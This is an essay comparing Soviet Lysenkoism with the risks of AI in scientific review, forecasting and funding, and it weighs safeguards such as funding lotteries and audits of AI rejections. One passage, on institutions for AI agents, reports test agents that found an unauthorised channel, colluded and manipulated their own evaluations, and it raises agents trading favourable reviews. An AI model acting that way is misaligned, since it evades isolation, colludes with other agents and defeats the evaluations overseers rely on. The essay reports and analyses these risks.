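Soviet officials replaced field trials with questionnaires, and Chinese officials staged harvests. An AI model has no power to cancel a field trial or stage a harvest, and AI has made one kind of independent test, the computer-checked proof, much easier to carry out. The danger is that researchers may stop collecting evidence from the real world. Messeri and Crockett describe proposals to replace human participants with AI, on the grounds that simulated people can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired. If a psychologist used one model both to suggest a hypothesis and to play the participants, the hypothesis would be tested on the system that produced it, much as Lysenko used questionnaires to test his own claims.

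### Newcomers and rare skills

After 1948, Lysenko's ally Prezent ran biology teaching in both Moscow and Leningrad, and students had little chance of hearing the other side. Today, a student with a dogmatic professor can ask a chatbot for the best case against anything the professor teaches. This advantage over Soviet students is smaller if the chatbot also presents only one view and students everywhere use the same chatbot.

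Students may also not notice how little they are learning. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students overestimated what they knew after answering test questions with AI. If newcomers to a field can't work without the model, few people in the field will be able to tell when the model is wrong.

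The last mechanism, the preservation of skills and materials, was badly weakened in 1948, when Soviet geneticists lost their textbooks and laboratory strains. Digital records are harder to destroy, and a model trained on old journals can explain a theory that nobody has defended for fifty years. But skills can fade without being attacked. Jimenez and colleagues cite economists who warn of "knowledge collapse", in which AI reduces the incentive to become an expert until too few experts remain to make deeper advances. Soviet geneticists knew what they were losing and hid some of it under other names, which people have no reason to do when they let a skill lapse because a machine does the work.

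### Forecasts that come true because scientists believe them

Some AI systems forecast which topics scientists will take up next, or which ideas they will find interesting. The developers of one such system, SciMuse, asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate 4,400 AI-generated ideas, and nearly a quarter of the ideas scored 4 or 5 out of 5. The developers then trained other systems to predict the ratings without the experts, and suggested that funding agencies might find such methods valuable.

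Khosrowi argues in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* that developers are wrong to treat these systems as mere predictors, because the predictions are performative, meaning they can affect what they predict. Scientists who read that a topic is about to grow may move into it and make it grow.

This makes the forecasts very hard to evaluate. Developers usually test them on past papers, which the forecasts could not have influenced. Suppose a system names 100 topics, and 30 of them would grow if nobody saw the list. If laboratories read the list and switch to its topics, 80 grow instead. The system's accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, but the system is no better at recognising good science.

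Khosrowi lists five effects such a system might have. It might speed up work that scientists would have done anyway, lead them to worthwhile work they would have missed, draw them into worthless work, keep them out of worthless work, or put them off worthwhile work they would otherwise have done. High accuracy is compatible with any of the five, because nobody can see what the same scientists would have studied without the forecasts.

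He also objects to using predictions as recommendations. Two ideas may be likely to appear together in a future paper because well-connected institutes work on both, or because a funder likes the combination. A system trained to predict papers has to learn these patterns, so it will recommend research that funders and well-connected institutes already favour.

Soviet officials could make every institute adopt Lysenko's theory, but they could not make branching wheat yield 15 tonnes a hectare, so a harvest forecast could fail however many people believed it. A forecast of what scientists will study lacks this check, because scientists who believe it can make it true by choosing their topics accordingly. As Khosrowi acknowledges, the harm is still largely hypothetical because scientists have not widely adopted these systems. Some scientists might also avoid the predicted topics to escape the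 competition, which would make the forecasts wrong.

### How benchmarks steer the models

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems. Spelda and Stritecky (2026) argue in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* that benchmarks are performative too. Scientists publish tests of what they would like AI to do, and developers improve their models on those tests, so the next models are especially good in the areas the tests cover. If this attracts more scientists to those areas, they will write more tests for them, and the gap between well-tested and neglected subjects will widen.

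Every test in this process could be valid, so Spelda and Stritecky think reviewers of benchmark problems should ask where a problem will steer the models as well as whether it is sound. They argue for this but do not measure the effect.

Machine learning researchers have already concentrated on a small number of datasets, many of which come from a few powerful institutions, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). A dominant benchmark favours methods that happen to suit its quirks, but when there are several, researchers can report the one on which their own system does best.

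In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta fears what he calls "hypernormal science", in which AI gets better at predicting within existing theories while people lose the ability to ask new kinds of question. His example is William Farr, who mapped London's cholera deaths in the mid-nineteenth century. Farr found that deaths fell with height above the Thames and blamed bad air collecting in low places, but the real cause was contaminated water. An AI trained on Farr's records might have predicted the next outbreak very well and scored highly on any benchmark made from them, which would have made doctors even more confident in the bad-air theory.

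Djajadikerta adds that the AI could never have found the microorganism, because the records did not mention one. This is true of a system that only fits data, and also of a person who only reads records. Other researchers found the microbes with microscopes. An AI that can request new measurements is in a better position than one limited to Farr's records, provided that somebody rewards it for making those requests.

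Benchmarks also appeal to managers, as Lysenko's promises did to officials, because people who can't judge the science can still compare two numbers. The difference is that anyone who thinks a benchmark is misleading can say so and publish a better one.

### The loop between AI authors and AI reviewers

Authors and reviewers could trap each other in habits that neither group wants. Liu and colleagues model this as a simple game in which authors choose between safe papers, written to please reviewers, and riskier exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and a quick look at surface signs of quality. People can make any of these choices without AI, but AI makes safe papers and quick reviews much easier to produce.

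In the paper's numerical example, an author gains 1 from an acceptance and loses 0.1 by producing a safe paper or 0.2 by producing an exploratory one. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of safe ones, while for quick reviewers these rates are reversed.

| | Safe paper | Exploratory paper |
|---|---|---|
| Author's average gain under careful review | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Author's average gain under quick review | 0.55 | 0.25 |

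Authors do better with safe papers once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. Reviewers prefer quick reviews once more than half of authors write safe papers, because there are then so many papers that careful reviewing is too much work. If both shares are above their thresholds, each group pushes the other further, until every paper is safe and every review is quick. If both are below, the community moves towards exploration and careful review. If only one is above, the outcome depends partly on which group changes its habits faster.

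A conference's statistics would not show the difference, since it accepts 65% of papers in either state. But if a safe paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the total value of the accepted papers falls by 40%. Even when every reviewer is careful, faster production alone can make safe papers the better choice for authors. An author who can write two safe papers in the time it takes to write one exploratory paper gains 0.70 instead of 0.45.

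Chinese officials were in a similar trap when they overstated their harvests in 1958, but they also had reason to fear punishment, while authors in this game fear only rejection.

In the game, the community would be better off with safe papers if they were worth more than exploratory ones. The loop also breaks if extra papers stop making careful review harder, as would happen if an AI could check a paper's code and data with little effort. So much depends on whether AI reduces the effort of checking papers as fast as it reduces the effort of writing them.

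### Objections to the comparison

The most serious objection to the comparison is that scientists who disagree with an AI system don't risk prison. Fear did much to keep Soviet biologists quiet, and without it a false doctrine would have been much harder to sustain. However, officials imposed vernalization while critics could still speak freely, so an authority can ignore good advice without frightening the people who give it. Trust in AI may also discourage criticism, as fear did. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people were readier to trust AI when a task seemed objective, when it was difficult and when they had too much to do. Reviewing papers often meets all three conditions. The objection still shows that the Soviet case is a poor guide to how harmful AI control would be.

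Another difference is that AI models have rivals. The ten models in *PAPERBENCHX* came from several American and Chinese companies, while Soviet plant breeders had one agricultural academy. Rivals are a good protection against deliberate steering. If one company trained its model to praise its own products, users who compared its answers with other models' would probably notice. Rivals protect much less against unintended narrowing, because different companies' models make many of the same mistakes, and comparing their answers would show only that the models agree.

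By making criticism easier, AI should help a great deal with false claims in published papers, which was where Soviet genetics failed most obviously. But criticism can't help with a study that nobody carried out, so AI is likely to improve how answers are checked sooner than how questions are chosen.

Defenders of AI also point out that human reviewers are biased and conservative. Khosrowi replies that automation standardises a flaw and spreads it. An applicant whom one reviewer dislikes can then no longer try a more sympathetic one. He concedes that developers can often reduce flaws in software more easily than anyone can reform people. For example, a funder could send a model 500 pairs of proposals, identical except for the applicant's university, and measure its bias in an afternoon. The defence is therefore a good one when somebody has thought to test for the bias.

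### How long a captured agenda would last

In the earlier cases, state control of science weakened for reasons that had little to do with the failures of the official doctrine. Decades of poor harvests did little on their own to end Lysenko's monopoly, which ended only after Khrushchev fell. Chinese research began to recover from the Cultural Revolution around the time Mao died. Science abroad also helped, as did scientists who quietly continued to work on genetics.

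Software does not die as political leaders do, so some people worry that a research agenda set by AI could become permanent. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how this might happen to beliefs in general. Models learn from what people write, and people learn from the models' output. If people trust the models too much, a whole population can become confident of something false. In real conversations with chatbots, the variety of concepts fell around the release of some new versions, which partly supports the hypothesis. However, the users were members of the public, and scientists can run experiments that may show a chatbot's claims are false.

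Lock-in could persist even though companies release new models every few months, because a new model may learn from papers and reviews that older models wrote, much as Lysenko's appointees trained their own successors. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) warns that this kind of training could lead to a collapse of scientific judgement. However, it covers only one or two rounds of training with a single family of models, and does not establish whether valid minority criticisms would disappear. Its measure of variety may also reflect style more than substance.

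The most alarming argument about lock-in concerns deliberate control by a ruler. Rulers have needed scientists, and this gave scientists some protection. Soviet physicists could shelter geneticists because the government needed the physicists, and Chinese leaders relaxed their policy in 1956 partly to win over Western-trained experts. A ruler with capable AI researchers could get weapons and medicines without such people, and could dismiss a whole profession without losing much. The AI systems would not write protest letters or hide forbidden seeds unless somebody had trained them to, and the ruler's successor could inherit the same obedient systems.

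One reply is that research still needs people to grow the plants, treat the patients and repair the instruments, and those people can see when the official results are wrong. This protection will shrink as robots improve, and it has always been weak in mathematics and theoretical physics.

Rulers need true answers, but that may not stop them from censoring an AI. Soviet leaders cared about wheat and still put up with Lysenko for decades, so a government might also tolerate an AI trained to deny that genes exist, even though it would be bad at breeding wheat. A ruler could also keep an accurate model for official use and give everyone else a doctored one, just as the Soviet government withheld economic data from its own economists. But the accurate model would contain all the forbidden science, and one leak would make that science available to everyone again.

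The best reply is that other countries would continue their research. A government that froze its own science would fall behind, and its scientists would eventually hear about discoveries made elsewhere, as Soviet biologists heard about DNA. This makes permanent capture by a single state unlikely. The reply is weaker for unintended narrowing, which could affect every country at once and leave no one to make the discoveries others missed. But researchers would only have to notice that narrowing and want something different for it to end, without a ruler having to die or lose power.

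## Safeguards the historical cases suggest, and the evidence for each

Researchers can notice that a field has narrowed only if some of them still work outside the favoured approach, and those researchers need funding. Soviet geneticists eventually found several funders. Sos Alikhanian defended genetics at the August 1948 session and later recanted, but in the 1950s he continued to study the genetics of microbes, first at an antibiotics institute under the Ministry of Health and then at the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre.

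A few historical cases can suggest safeguards but can't show how well they work in general. Most of the useful evidence comes from funders and conferences that have since tried similar measures.

### Several funders, and different people for different decisions

A second patron can help even from a weak position. The memoir *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia* calls the founding of the genetics institute in Novosibirsk a daring challenge to the country's top officials. Even so, about a hundred people from the author's university cohort in Moscow moved to the new science city in 1958.

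Funders that use AI are independent only if they judge differently, so the equivalent safeguard is for them to use different systems or criteria, and for some funders to use no AI. Funders also follow one another without software. Trattner and LaRosa cite a Dutch study of early-career applicants who had nearly identical review scores but fell on either side of a funding threshold. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. The study did not find that better research explained the gap. An AI system that reads applicants' records could make this worse, so a funder might hide earlier awards from it. Having many funders raises administrative costs, and more bad projects will be funded.

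Lysenko's career shows why the same person should not make every kind of decision. After August 1948 he ran the genetics department at the Timiryazev Academy, a leading agricultural college, as well as VASKhNIL and the Institute of Genetics. He could influence what breeders studied, who got posts and what students learned. An AI model would have similar influence if it suggested a question to an applicant, scored the proposal for a funder and reviewed the finished paper for a journal. If it overrated a method, it would probably do so at all three stages.

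Using a different model for each decision is easy but a weak safeguard, because the models share so many errors. Leaving at least one decision to people is safer. Trattner and LaRosa give the example of the James Lind Alliance, which brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose unanswered health questions for researchers to answer. This shows that choosing questions can be separated from answering them, but nobody seems to have tested whether doing so leads to better research. The main drawback is that people who don't know the methods may choose questions that nobody can yet answer.

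### Money for minority approaches

By letting the geneticist Wacław Gajewski continue his research, Polish officials preserved expertise that the country later needed, at very little cost.

Some funders now try to protect unpopular ideas with a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer save a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer one in one of its programmes since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. A funder that screens proposals with AI could let each human reviewer rescue one that the AI rejected.

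Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind these votes on 10,625 papers that the ICLR machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, it could have chosen the rejected papers with the highest average scores or those that one reviewer liked much more than the others did. The first group later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than the second (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09), and the second did no better than papers drawn at random.

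This is fairly strong evidence against using a single reviewer's support to find papers that will be cited. It is weaker evidence against protecting minority views, because researchers mostly cite work that fits what they are already doing, so a test based on citations favours the majority's taste. Wang also studied average citations, whereas a golden ticket is meant to catch the rare paper that changes a field. Nobody in this test used a real ticket, and a reviewer who could save only one proposal might choose it for reasons the scores don't reflect.

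Trattner and LaRosa suggest small preparation grants for good questions that can't yet compete, such as how news systems serve a language with no dataset. Reviewers would judge applications by how much uncertainty the work would resolve. These grants seem a better use of reserved money than a golden ticket when the obstacle is missing data rather than a hostile panel, but they are only a proposal. Any reserve takes money from proposals that more reviewers wanted to fund. Funders may also need patience, since the comparison of Hughes investigators with NIH grant holders suggests that scientists try more new directions when early failure doesn't end their funding.

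### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough and a random draw picks among them. None of the governments in these histories distributed research money by lottery, but doing so would have removed one of Lysenko's advantages. Officials backed whoever promised the fastest results, whereas in a partial lottery an applicant who has passed the threshold gains nothing by promising new wheat in two years instead of five.

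*Research Funding* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) argued for such a lottery because panels can't reliably rank the best proposals. An Australian analysis that Wang cites supports this argument. It repeatedly redrew reviewers' scores at random to simulate choosing different reviewers, and 59% of 620 funded grants lost their funding in at least some of the redraws.

A lottery should also waste less of applicants' time. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions (2018)* explains why with a mathematical model. In an ordinary competition, as grants become scarcer, applicants have to work harder on their proposals or accept a lower chance of winning. In a lottery, they compete only to enter the draw, and a place in the draw is worth less when there are fewer grants, so they have less reason to spend more time on their proposals.

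The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany introduced a lottery in 2017 for risky projects of up to €120,000. In each round, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals, and the foundation then drew the same number at random from all the eligible ones. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, an article for the foundation, reports that women's share of grants rose from one in six to one in four, which matched their share of applications. About 60% of grant holders had published results, whether the jury or the draw had chosen them. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the two groups' work was equally good. The programme funded only 183 projects, so a real difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed, and whether grant holders published anything is a poor measure of the quality of their work.

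The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, awards its small grants by lottery among all the applications that pass its threshold, about 60% of the total. The number of applicants grew by about 70% after the lottery began, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%. The lottery may therefore have changed who applied more than it changed which applicants won. The academy extended the trial to 2028 because it did not yet know how the research would turn out.

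Results are less impressive at Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which uses a draw only for proposals just below the top band. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) found that the effect on bias was small and often not statistically significant. Men's success rate was about 2 percentage points higher than women's, but a more typical draw would have left a gap of about 4 points, so part of the apparent fairness was luck. NERC points out that a draw can't undo bias in how proposals were sorted into bands. Similarly, if AI triage rejects every proposal of some kind, a lottery among the rest won't bring any of them back.

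A draw at the start avoids this problem. A German foundation for innovation in higher education asked applicants for only 1,500 characters, drew lots among the eligible entries, and invited the winners to write full proposals for review. In 2024 it drew 500 of 5,792 entries and eventually funded 152 projects. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that this cost applicants, reviewers and staff €4.2 million worth of time, 68% less than if everyone who was likely to apply had written a full proposal. Women received about 47% of the grants, compared with 38% in the first year, when the foundation used first come, first served. The grants were for teaching rather than research, and other things may have changed between those years. Applicants were almost evenly split on whether they preferred this method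 to ordinary review.

Such a lottery, like CRANE's triage, cuts the number of proposals that people have to read. Suppose a funder has 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are excellent, and ten of those use an unusual method. If it discards half at random, it will keep about 50 excellent proposals, including about five unusual ones. An AI might keep 80 of the excellent proposals but none of the unusual ones. A funder that cares only about this year's average would do better with the AI. But if the same proposals go to three funders that all use it, the unusual ones never reach a panel. With three separate lotteries, each unusual proposal would have a seven in eight chance of reaching at least one panel.

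The drawback of a lottery is that good proposals can lose by chance. In the German draw, even the best idea had less than a 9% chance of reaching a reviewer. Lotteries among proposals that pass a threshold have a milder version of this flaw, which *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty (2025)* describes as a weaker proposal winning when a clearly stronger one loses. Funders can reduce it by funding the clearly strongest proposals before the draw, as the Volkswagen Foundation and NERC do.

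### Auditing what an AI rejects

Lysenko judged vernalization from farms that had used it, with no untreated plots for comparison. A funder that tracks only the proposals its AI lets through makes a similar mistake. The funder can correct this by having people read a random sample of the rejected proposals.

Suppose an AI rejects 500 of 1,000 proposals. Reviewers read a random 50 of the 500 and say they would have funded five of them, or 10%. The best estimate is then that the AI rejected 50 proposals that people would have funded. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n is

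1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/50) ≈ 0.08

so the true share is probably between 2% and 18%. This formula is rough when the count is as small as five. A more accurate one, the Wilson interval, gives about 4% to 21%, or between 22 and 107 proposals.

Suppose people also funded 100 of the 500 proposals that the AI passed. The AI is then better than chance, because reviewers wanted 20% of the proposals it passed and only 10% of those it rejected. But it has still lost 50 of about 150 fundable proposals, or a third. The margin of error puts the loss anywhere from 18% to 52%. That range is too wide to compare two good systems, but it shows that the AI is losing more than a few fundable proposals. If the reviewers had wanted none of the 50 rejected proposals they sampled, the true share of fundable proposals among those rejected could still be as high as 6%, or about 30 proposals. Combining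 four similar rounds would reduce the margin of error in the first example from 8 points to about 4.

The funder has to mix the 50 proposals the AI rejected with others, so that the reviewers don't know which ones it rejected. The reviewers should also apply the same standard to every proposal, since it is easy to approve one when no money is at stake.

The Australian analysis showed that people's choices are an unreliable standard, so the funder could run the same audit on proposals that people had rejected. If a second group of reviewers would have funded 9% of those, the AI's 10% would not be unusual. A sample of 50 may also miss a bias against a small group of proposals. If 5% of the rejected proposals use an unusual method, the sample will contain only two or three that use it, so the funder may need to sample more of those.

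An audit like this takes little of reviewers' time. Reviewers in the German scheme took about 1.9 hours to read each full proposal, so two reviewers for each of 50 proposals would need about 190 hours. Funding some of the proposals that the reviewers liked would cost more, but it would produce results to check. Wang describes a precedent in American medical research, where a temporary budget increase allowed the national heart and lung institute to fund 165 grants that would normally have missed the cut. These grants had about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 grants that had made the cut, although the comparison could not prove that the two groups were equally good. No funder seems to have published an audit of this kind for an AI system.

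### Appeals and outcome data

After the war, Soviet biologists sent the party's Central Committee many complaints about Lysenko. These did little good, since the same committee approved his speech in 1948. A right of appeal is therefore useful only if the appeal is heard by someone who did not make the original decision. An appeal against a rejection by an AI system would need to go to someone who neither runs the system nor answers to whoever bought it.

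CRANE decided to review its rejected applications again after a public protest rather than a formal appeal. There seems to be no controlled trial of appeals against AI decisions. The nearest evidence is that reviewers at the "la Caixa" Foundation reinstated more than a third of the proposals its AI had flagged. If 100 of 500 rejected applicants appealed and two people read each proposal, the work would take about 380 hours at the German reviewers' speed. Appeals also favour confident applicants with time to spare. An audit avoids this bias by including people who would never complain, but it gives no remedy to applicants outside the sample. A funder could reasonably offer both.

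According to Borinskaya and colleagues, Vavilov had organised a broad network of breeding stations and a state system for testing plant varieties. The country could test new crops, but officials did not wait for a trial of vernalization, so better testing facilities would not have been enough to stop it. A funder could avoid the officials' mistake by refusing to use an AI tool to screen applications until someone other than its seller has tested it on applications the seller has never seen.

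The funder also needs to know what happened to applicants it rejected. Wang could find later citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and the missing ones may have done better or worse than the rest. A funder can follow its own applicants more easily, but has to wait years for the results. Such checks can reveal poor judgment by people as well as machines. Wang cites a study of 6,873 heart and lung grants in which panel rankings were barely better than chance at identifying the grants that produced a paper among the most-cited tenth. Since that study included only funded grants, it can't show how well the panels recognised bad proposals.

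### Varied models and a record of which one judged

American geneticists were a useful check on Lysenko because they had trained outside the Soviet Union. AI models from different companies are a weaker check on one another because they share many errors. Comparing them could still help expose a company that steered its own model.

Recording which model and version judged each proposal is more clearly worthwhile than insisting on varied models, because it takes little effort and variety may mean using a less accurate model. If a model turns out to undervalue fieldwork, the funder can find the proposals it scored and reassess them. An editor could also give less weight to two reviews that came from the same model. The record has to be automatic, because people have reasons not to volunteer it. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose any use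 of a language model, and that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they know AI helped to write it. Jimenez and colleagues also propose monitoring where models' training data come from, so that developers can see when models are learning from other models' output.

### Training people who can judge without AI

Leningrad University began teaching genetics again in 1955, but the first new Soviet genetics textbook since the August session, by Mikhail Lobashev, did not appear until 1963. Rebuilding was slow even though some of the earlier geneticists had survived.

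Students can now lose skills even when nobody bans a subject. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments in which people learned to program with or without a language model. Both groups learned about the same amount on average, but results among those with the model depended on how they used it. Those who asked for solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more. This supports teaching students how to use AI rather than banning it, though learning to program is only a small part of learning to judge research.

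Students who write their own code and first drafts will probably publish less at first than those who delegate this work to AI, so supervisors and hiring committees have to allow for this. Castellacci and colleagues mention the counterargument that calculators did not destroy mathematical reasoning. Even if AI is equally harmless for most students, the other safeguards need some people who can assess a proposal without it. If the reviewers in an audit had learned their standards from the model they were auditing, they would agree with most of its rejections and report that very little good research had been lost.

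### Seven principles for institutions of AI agents

Most of these safeguards assume that people do the research and AI helps to judge it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) considers a science in which AI agents are the authors, reviewers and editors. The essay derives seven principles from studies of how people share resources and correct one another's beliefs.

| Principle | How it would apply to AI researchers | Closest existing evidence |
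|---|---|---|
| Contribute in return for benefits | Agents' operators earn the right to submit papers by providing good reviews | When applicants assessed one another's proposals, UKRI reached decisions 53–65% faster |
| Make authority accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their role only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | CRANE reversed its triage after protests |
| Separate different functions | One process checks whether a claim is sound and another decides how much attention it deserves | No direct comparison |
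| Keep judges varied and independent | Reviewers come from different operators and record their views before seeing anyone else's | Simulations favour variety, but real models share many errors |
| Build in criticism and correction | Journals reward replication and update the status of published claims | Computer-checked proofs have exposed published mistakes |
| Let people set the direction | People choose goals and limits, and agents choose methods | AI designs experiments well when people set the goal |
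| Learn from experience | Institutions compare different rules and revise them | Two conferences have run randomised trials of AI in reviewing |

Törnberg presents all seven principles as hypotheses and reports no test of any of them on groups of AI agents. The evidence in the table comes from other settings and covers only parts of the principles. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that applies the first five principles, but the essay includes no results from it.

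Rules that work for people may fail with agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's security tests were supposed to work in isolation. Törnberg describes how they found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. If agents can do this, a journal can't ensure that they review independently just by assigning them separately. Agents might also trade favourable reviews to earn the right to publish. But agents are much easier to experiment on than scientists. A researcher can give identical groups of agents the same papers with known errors, change one rule for one group, and see which group finds more errors.

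### Whether these safeguards would have protected Lysenko

The main objection to protecting dissent is that Lysenko was a dissenter. He was an outsider with an idea that most specialists doubted, and he received the kind of help that a fund for minority approaches would offer. After the famine of 1932–33, the agriculture minister, Iakov Iakovlev, asked Vavilov to fully assist Lysenko's work, and Vavilov did so in good faith. Lysenko still presented himself as a victim long after he gained power. In 1948, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, he complained to Stalin of persecution and offered to resign as president of the agricultural academy, and his critic Yuri Zhdanov had to apologise. At the August session, nearly all of Lysenko's supporters complained that geneticists had oppressed them.

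Letting people pursue an idea is different from giving them power over their rivals. The four specialists who called vernalization promising in 1929 were willing to have it tested. If officials had taken their advice, Lysenko would have had some fields, a salary and a few years to test his method, while other people weighed the harvest. He would probably have wasted some money, but the great harm came from the order to use the method everywhere and from his later control of other people's posts, journals and students.

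A grant for a minority approach should pay for the holders' own work but give them no say over whether their opponents get money. Their claims should still face independent tests, and nobody should apply their results widely until those results have passed. A rejected applicant should be able to ask for a second reading of their proposal, but no appeals process should grant a request for action against rival researchers, such as Lysenko's request to Stalin in October 1947 for administrative measures against geneticists.

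This distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because money and recognition can bring power. Vavilov's support helped Lysenko acquire the reputation he later used against Vavilov. Funders can limit this by keeping protected grants small and renewing them only after an outside review. But strict reviews would also end slow projects that deserve patience, such as du Toit's work on continental drift. One solution is to set each project's deadline according to what it promises. Lysenko promised new varieties within three years, so officials could have checked his results then. Du Toit did not promise anyone a bigger harvest, so nobody lost much by waiting.

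Some protected projects will be worthless, and AI makes it easy to produce plausible proposals for bad ideas. A minimum standard would keep out many of these proposals, but the people or programs that apply it may also reject good ideas that look strange. If a funder reserves 5% of its budget for protected projects and they all fail, it loses only that 5%.

None of these safeguards would have restrained Stalin, because a government that can order farms to chill their seed can also cancel an audit or dismiss the auditors. They are more useful when a funder relies too heavily on one system or a research community has stopped considering alternatives. Research in other countries is still the most dependable protection against a ruler determined to impose a doctrine.
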